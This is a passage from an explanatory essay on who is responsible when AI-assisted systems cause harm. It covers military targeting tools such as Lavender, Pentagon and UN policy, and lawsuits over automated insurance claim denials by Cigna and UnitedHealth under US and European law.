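2. A machine that learns acts on rules that no person wrote, so its makers and users cannot fully predict or control its behaviour.
3. For some of the harm such machines cause, therefore, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow applied this idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He began from the principle that fighting a war justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it. He then considered who could be answerable when a weapon chooses the wrong target. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, and cannot control what it learns. The commander did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

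A person approves Lavender's flags, so it is not the kind of weapon Sparrow had in mind. But an officer who checks only that a voice is male knows almost nothing about whether the speaker is a militant. If blame requires knowledge and control, this approval is not enough to make the officer responsible for a wrongful strike.

The best reply is that other people did have the necessary knowledge and control. Nobody could predict which civilians Lavender would wrongly mark, but the army knew from its own check to expect about one wrong flag in ten. A manufacturer that knows one in ten of its brakes will fail is to blame for the crashes, even though it cannot predict which cars will crash. Likewise, the people who approved Lavender for general use, lowered its threshold or demanded more targets are responsible for the errors that predictably followed. Steve Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment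 for International Peace, made a similar point to a congressional commission in September 2026. He said that if commanders decide a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within a framework that people set.

Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. A commander who fires inaccurate artillery accepts the risk of hitting the wrong place, and an army might treat an autonomous weapon the same way. He thought this would become unfair as the weapon made more of its own choices. That objection is weaker for a decision-support system whose error rate the army has measured and whose threshold its officers can change at any time.

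One officer may set the threshold, another the daily quota and a third the number of reviewers, and each can say that somebody else decided on the combination. After Minab, it was similarly unclear who was supposed to notice that the intelligence was outdated. An army could avoid much of this confusion by naming in advance one commander who must approve the threshold, quota and staffing together.

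### Blaming the nearest person

Without such an arrangement, blame may fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, an operator with little control can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the reputation of the wider system.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The operators believed the valve had closed, and early accounts of the accident emphasised their errors.

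The description also fits the officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for the Patriot launch that hit the F/A-18. But militaries often blame nobody. The Vincennes inquiry, for example, found no culpable conduct. After the embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer, reprimanded six other people and praised one who had questioned the target. The dismissed officer had helped select the building, so he was not just a scapegoat.

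Requiring a person to approve each flagged target could lead to more misplaced blame, because the record shows who gave the approval and when but may not show a commander's spoken demand for more targets. Logging who set the threshold and the quota would help an investigator look beyond the last person to approve the target.

### Control without approving every strike

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often demand "meaningful human control". Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for such control. The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its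 effects.

Lavender, as Abraham's sources describe it, seems to fail the tracking condition. If a militant gave his phone to his brother, the brother's innocence made no difference to the score or the approval. The tracing condition is easier to meet, since senior officers knew the approximate error rate when they authorised the system. Someone can therefore be to blame for a wrongful strike even when the system is not under meaningful control.

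Neither condition requires a person to approve every strike. Some defenders of autonomous weapons argue that people can use their judgment beforehand, by testing a weapon and limiting what kinds of targets it may attack, where and when. In their view, the commander who deploys it within those limits is then responsible for the result. This is a serious alternative to nominal review, because a commander who has studied a weapon's error rate under realistic conditions may understand the risk better than a reviewer who has 20 seconds per target. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has said he can imagine AI choosing targets, provided people are confident it will direct violence only where they intend, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

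The argument depends on officers using the weapon under the conditions in which it was tested, which they did not do when they changed Lavender's threshold. It also depends on someone testing and monitoring the weapon. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises answers from an official on each project. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all 300. But the office that helps staff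 apply the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

### Pentagon Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also relies heavily on checks before deployment. Issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, it requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Some autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

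The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American officials have explained that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and does not have to mean manual control of each shot. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the survey on identifying aircraft and then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

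The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quotes the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." Lavender and Maven do not meet this definition, because a person has to act on their output. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

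Too broad a definition of the term would cover every map and database a targeting team uses. A narrower rule could cover software that proposes or ranks specific people or places to attack. But extending the directive would not be enough, because its central phrase concerns what a system's design allows. A system might let an officer study the raw intelligence for an hour, but the officer's commander might allow only 20 seconds.

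The same problem was overlooked in the early 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Villar objects that this limit makes human approval look like the main safeguard. The reported use of Claude to find possible targets in Iran would be within the limit as long as a person approved the targets.

### Changes in 2026

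In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to the Russian-language outlet RTVI, which cites The Washington Post.

The memorandum makes commanders accountable "at every level of command", but that passage concerns free speech, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. It does not address who answers for killing a foreign civilian.

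The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them.

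The same doctrine makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, and for following the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. This supports the view that a commander who sets an impossible pace should answer for the errors. The doctrine is military policy, however, and does not create a crime or give victims a right to compensation.

### Finding out who was responsible

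Investigators need records and staff to work out who was at fault. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general published a review of the department's programme for reducing and responding to civilian harm. Military Times reports that the programme had lost or reassigned staff, that funding for its civilian harm data platform had ended, and that a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The review did not assess AI, but an investigation into an AI-assisted strike would need the same people and data.

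The September hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of House members that can hold hearings but cannot pass laws. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI was involved, which current law does not specifically require. Feldstein wanted the military to review past strikes to see whether its systems had identified targets correctly. The two proposals would work best together, since disclosing that AI was involved would not show whether it had made a mistake.

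Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission to consider more than how autonomous a system is. He suggested asking whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in the input can greatly alter a statistical system's output, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why a complex system made a recommendation. Even when an army cannot reconstruct the reasons for a recommendation, it can record who chose to rely on it.

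### The UN weapons talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and any of the treaty's 128 member states can block an agreement. The draft they were discussing in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint.

The expert group's chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the negotiations, reported that American and Russian diplomats had weakened the draft during about 15 hours of closed talks. Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, which relays the Post's report, says they removed requirements for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and a provision requiring a person to check certain targets identified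 by AI before an attack. The US State Department and the Russian foreign ministry did not respond to the Post, according to RTVI.

The deleted provision would have come closer to covering the software used in Gaza and Iran than the Pentagon directive does. But an army could have complied by having an officer listen for a man's voice, unless the provision also defined what a check involves.

When the member states met again in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding treaty. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Early on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years working on an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)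 reports that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. The physicist and campaigner Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed to talk "for the 14th year", according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report.

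Even a binding treaty might not cover strikes that a person reviews only nominally. The March draft applied its standard of human judgment to systems that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. If the final version keeps that scope, an army could avoid the standard by having someone approve each target, however briefly.

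## Who answers for a wrongful denial

Patients start from a stronger position than the family of someone killed in a strike, because they have a contract with their insurer and courts will hear a dispute about it. What they can win depends on where their insurance came from. Federal law controls most plans from private employers and all of Medicare Advantage, and leaves state law a limited role in both.

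### What the law asks of a reviewer

When an employer plan denies a claim, ERISA, the 1974 federal law on employee benefits, entitles the patient to a "full and fair review". Under the Labor Department's regulations, the reviewer can't be the person who made the first decision or that person's subordinate. The reviewer must consider everything the patient submits and, if the denial rested on a medical judgment, consult a suitably trained health professional. These conditions are fairly strict, but they apply only to appeals, which most patients never file.

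Medicare Advantage rules also require a physician or another professional with expertise in the relevant field to review the decision before an insurer first refuses care as medically unnecessary.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so. The law also bars insurers from using tools that rely solely on data about groups of patients. Several other states have passed related laws. Arizona's, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually.

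| Rule | Applies to | What the reviewer must consider | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERISA | Appeals in most private employers' plans | Everything the patient submits | A new reviewer who does not defer to the first decision |
| Medicare Advantage | Denials on medical grounds | Medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes | A different physician decides a medical appeal |
| SB 1120 | Medical denials by plans that California regulates | The doctor's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | Software may not make the decision |
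| Arizona's law | Medical denials by insurers that Arizona regulates | No detailed list | The medical director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review, though several set a maximum. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to answer ordinary prior authorization requests within seven days. Deadlines protect patients from long waits, but they can only speed up reviews.

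The rules on information indirectly set a minimum review time, because nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A doctor who signs a batch of denials without opening a file would violate them. The rules are much less useful against Cigna's allowance of four minutes per request, since a doctor can skim a file in that time and truthfully claim to have considered it.

A separate federal rule bars health plans from basing reviewers' pay or promotion on how likely they are to support a denial, but it does not forbid rewarding them for speed.

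### The suit against Cigna

Cigna members sued in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023, four months after ProPublica's report on PxDx. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) decided which of their claims could continue.

| Claim | Result in March 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cigna owes the patients benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed for all six plaintiffs |
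| Cigna broke its duty to follow the plans' terms (ERISA) | Continued for three: Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas |
| Cigna competed unfairly by breaking a California law on medical reviews | Continued for two: Dababneh and Abbas |

The claim for benefits failed because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. The other two claims depended on who had made the decisions. The plaintiffs argued that Cigna's plans required a medical director to judge medical necessity. Cigna answered that its doctors used PxDx to approve or deny claims. Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

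The California claim rests on a law older than SB 1120. Under the older law, only a licensed physician or a competent health professional may deny care on medical grounds. Drozd reasoned that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. In effect, he read a requirement for real review into a law that specifies only who must decide.

Judge Drozd assumed the plaintiffs' account was true, as judges must at this stage. Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, called the ruling a partial summary judgment, but Drozd did not decide whether Cigna had broken the law.

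It can be hard for patients to find out whether software played a part. Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named, could not pursue the two claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that her file contained none, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. In 2016, Randall Rentsch received a letter that mentioned PxDx, but he said he learned what Cigna was doing only from ProPublica's article in 2023. By then, it was too late for him to bring the California claim.

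A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed Abdulhussein Abbas from the case in August. That leaves two named plaintiffs, and only Samantha Dababneh still has a claim under California law. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. According to Hoff (2026) in Law360, they argued that a class action was the only realistic way to handle the case; few people would hire a lawyer over a $350 blood test.

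PxDx applied the same kind of rule to everyone, which helps the argument for a class action. The plaintiffs can ask whether the process was lawful without asking a doctor to reread 3 million files. But if they wanted payment for each denied claim, they might have to show which patients' plans covered the care.

The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives Cigna until 11 January 2027 to respond and the plaintiffs until 15 March to reply, so a decision on the class is unlikely before spring. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has already produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides are sharing witnesses with a second class action over PxDx, in Connecticut.

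### The suit against UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage members sued over nH Predict in November 2023 and brought seven claims under state law. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of them. The Medicare Act overrides state law on subjects covered by Medicare's own standards, which include how insurers make coverage decisions. Judge John Tunheim therefore could not apply state law to decide whether using nH Predict was reasonable.

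The judge could still consider whether UnitedHealth had followed its own plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. He therefore let two claims continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty of good faith that the law reads into contracts.

A promise in a plan document is a weak basis for holding an insurer accountable, because the insurer writes the document. If UnitedHealth changed the wording to say that software makes some of the decisions, future patients might have no such claim. The Medicare rule requiring a clinician would still apply, but the government is mainly responsible for enforcing it.

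Medicare patients must normally complete a four-stage appeal before they sue, and none of these plaintiffs had done so. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that came close to the final stage to keep them out of court. Tunheim assumed the allegations were true and excused the plaintiffs from completing the appeal. Patients in a parallel suit over nH Predict accuse Humana of also paying claims to keep them from reaching the final stage, according to a *Memorandum Opinion Order* (2025) in that case.

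UnitedHealth then asked to address first whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required the company to produce many, but not all, of the records the plaintiffs wanted.

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and who developed it | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
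| Savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth | Its general revenue and profits |
| Records of government investigations into its use of AI for post-acute claims | Internal investigations into its other AI tools |
| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records for naviHealth's other staff |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board | |

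Without the data and rules, the plaintiffs will struggle to measure how often nH Predict's forecasts were wrong. But their contract claim depends on who made the decisions. The evaluation and pay records may be more useful for establishing that, because they could confirm or refute the report that UnitedHealth expected staff to follow the forecasts strictly.

According to the order, UnitedHealth told the court that it first used nH Predict on 1 July 2019. The 2020 jump in its nursing-facility denials therefore came after it started using the program, although naviHealth did not begin to take over these patients' care until 2021.

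### What a patient can win

Under ERISA, a patient who wins usually gets the benefit the plan should have paid, and the court may add legal fees. ERISA doesn't allow punitive damages or compensation for pain, lost earnings or death.

The Supreme Court applied these limits in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004). Aetna had refused to pay for the painkiller that Juan Davila's doctor prescribed, and Davila had a severe reaction to the substitute he took. He sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. The court unanimously held that ERISA blocked the suit. It noted that Davila could have bought the prescribed drug himself and sought reimbursement, which is not an option for a patient who cannot afford $50,000 for surgery.

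Congress wanted employers to face one set of predictable rules across the country, since the threat of large damages might lead some to offer worse plans or none. These limits serve that goal, but they also weaken the financial reason to review claims carefully.

Suppose an insurer wrongly denies claims of $16,000 each, about the average cost of a nursing-facility stay. If 18 percent of patients appeal, as they did in the inspector general's study of these facilities, and all of them win, the insurer keeps the money in the other 82 percent of cases. Wrong denials would cost the insurer as much on average as paying at once only if each appeal it lost cost it about $73,000 ($16,000 × 82/18) on top of the claim itself.

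The calculation leaves out the cost of handling appeals and the damage to the insurer's reputation, and it does not imply that insurers deny valid claims on purpose. But an insurer that reviews claims more carefully will spend more on doctors and also pay out more in claims.

A large enough fine could make wrongful denials costly for insurers. In 2020 California's Department of Managed Health Care fined Aetna $500,000 for wrongly denying emergency room claims. Cigna had expected to save almost five times that amount each year by using PxDx to deny a single kind of nerve test.

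A court order to change how Cigna handles claims may matter more than payments, and Drozd held that ERISA would at least allow such an injunction. If the court required a doctor to open every file, reviewing cheap claims would cost Cigna more than it saved. Cigna might then go back to paying many of them automatically, as it did with the nerve test before PxDx.

The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have tried another way around the limits. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that one measure of the harm is how much members overpaid for their plans, because UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of the promised review. This could produce large damages without proof that any particular denial was wrong. But about three-quarters of Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one, so many may have overpaid little or nothing.

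UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. It raised this defence more than a year after the deadline, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She has not ruled on whether the defence is valid.

### Efforts to override state laws

State laws on AI in insurance already have large gaps. If an employer pays its workers' claims itself and hires an insurer only to process them, ERISA exempts the plan from state insurance law. Roughly two-thirds of American workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Tunheim's reasoning suggests that federal law would also override SB 1120 for Medicare Advantage plans.

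Plans that employers buy from an insurer are different, because ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance. Drozd found that California's older law on medical reviews is such a law. He reasoned that it changes the bargain between insurers and customers, since Californians can no longer accept review by someone other than a clinician in return for a lower premium.

Some politicians want to remove state AI laws more broadly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of them for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop this provision. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that keep burdensome ones.

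Supporters argue that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. However, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a court would have to strike the law down or Congress would have to override it. State insurance laws also have some protection that other AI laws lack, because under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 a general federal law does not displace state insurance regulation unless that law specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still override SB 1120, but would probably have to make that intention clear.

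### European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person must then still be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by having someone approve the result. European data protection authorities advise that token approval is not enough and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

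In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice further narrowed the gap in responsibility for automated refusals. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, and a bank uses the scores to decide whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, neither company might have had to answer for an automated refusal.

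By the same logic, nH Predict's forecast could count as a decision in Europe if reviewers nearly always followed it. But the court did not say how strong the reliance has to be, and a high agreement rate would not by itself prove that reviewers relied on the forecast.

The EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer more directly. Article 14 requires designers of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stay aware of "automation bias". Another article requires organisations that use these systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

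These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, the act may not cover military targeting or insurance claims decisions. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, as well as decisions about public benefits, but does not specifically mention a private insurer's review of claims.

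### Whether requiring a human does any good

Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, argues that rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for a person to oversee an algorithm. In his view, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. A policy that assumes they can, he argues, will make a flawed algorithm seem safe enough to use and let the agency and the software's maker shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

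The first part is true of many reviewers but not all. Staff at the child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow a wrong score, and West Point cadets resisted most wrong advice. Medical directors who see only billing codes can't do the same.

In court, Cigna pointed to its doctors' approval as evidence that it had obeyed the law, although the plaintiffs say those doctors never opened a file. A doctor blamed for such approvals would be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person held responsible for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

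But the same rule allowed the patients to sue. If California had not required a clinician to decide, and Cigna's plans had not promised a medical director, the plaintiffs would have had few grounds to challenge a process that ran without doctors. Even if the requirement caught very few errors, it made Cigna answer for how that process worked.

Lawyers can also question a reviewer under oath, which they cannot do with software. A former Aetna medical director testified in a California lawsuit that he never looked at patients' medical records when deciding whether to approve care, and relied on information from nurses. After CNN reported this in 2018, the state's insurance commissioner opened an investigation. In the Cigna case, the plaintiffs' lawyers had questioned a company representative and seven other witnesses by August 2026.

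Reviewers with a medical licence can face discipline too. In the 1990s the medical director of an Arizona insurer refused to approve a gallbladder operation that the patient's surgeon thought necessary. The surgeon operated anyway and complained to the state medical board, which sent the director a letter of concern. In *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners* (1997), an appeals court held that the board had the power to do so, because the director had made a medical decision.

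This kind of discipline may make a doctor more willing to resist pressure from an employer. But if only the doctor is disciplined, that supports Green's warning about blame. A medical director who has four minutes for each request can't change that alone, and the next director will face the same target.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that there is evidence its proposed form of oversight works, and then to submit that case for public review. He would not simply remove the person. For an insurer, the evidence could be how often its doctors catch planted errors. Requiring a named doctor to make each decision is compatible with this test and would cover a different failure, because the doctor could testify about what the company asked for. The order in the UnitedHealth case already covers more than the person who signed the denial,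 since the company must also hand over records of how it evaluated and paid its reviewers.
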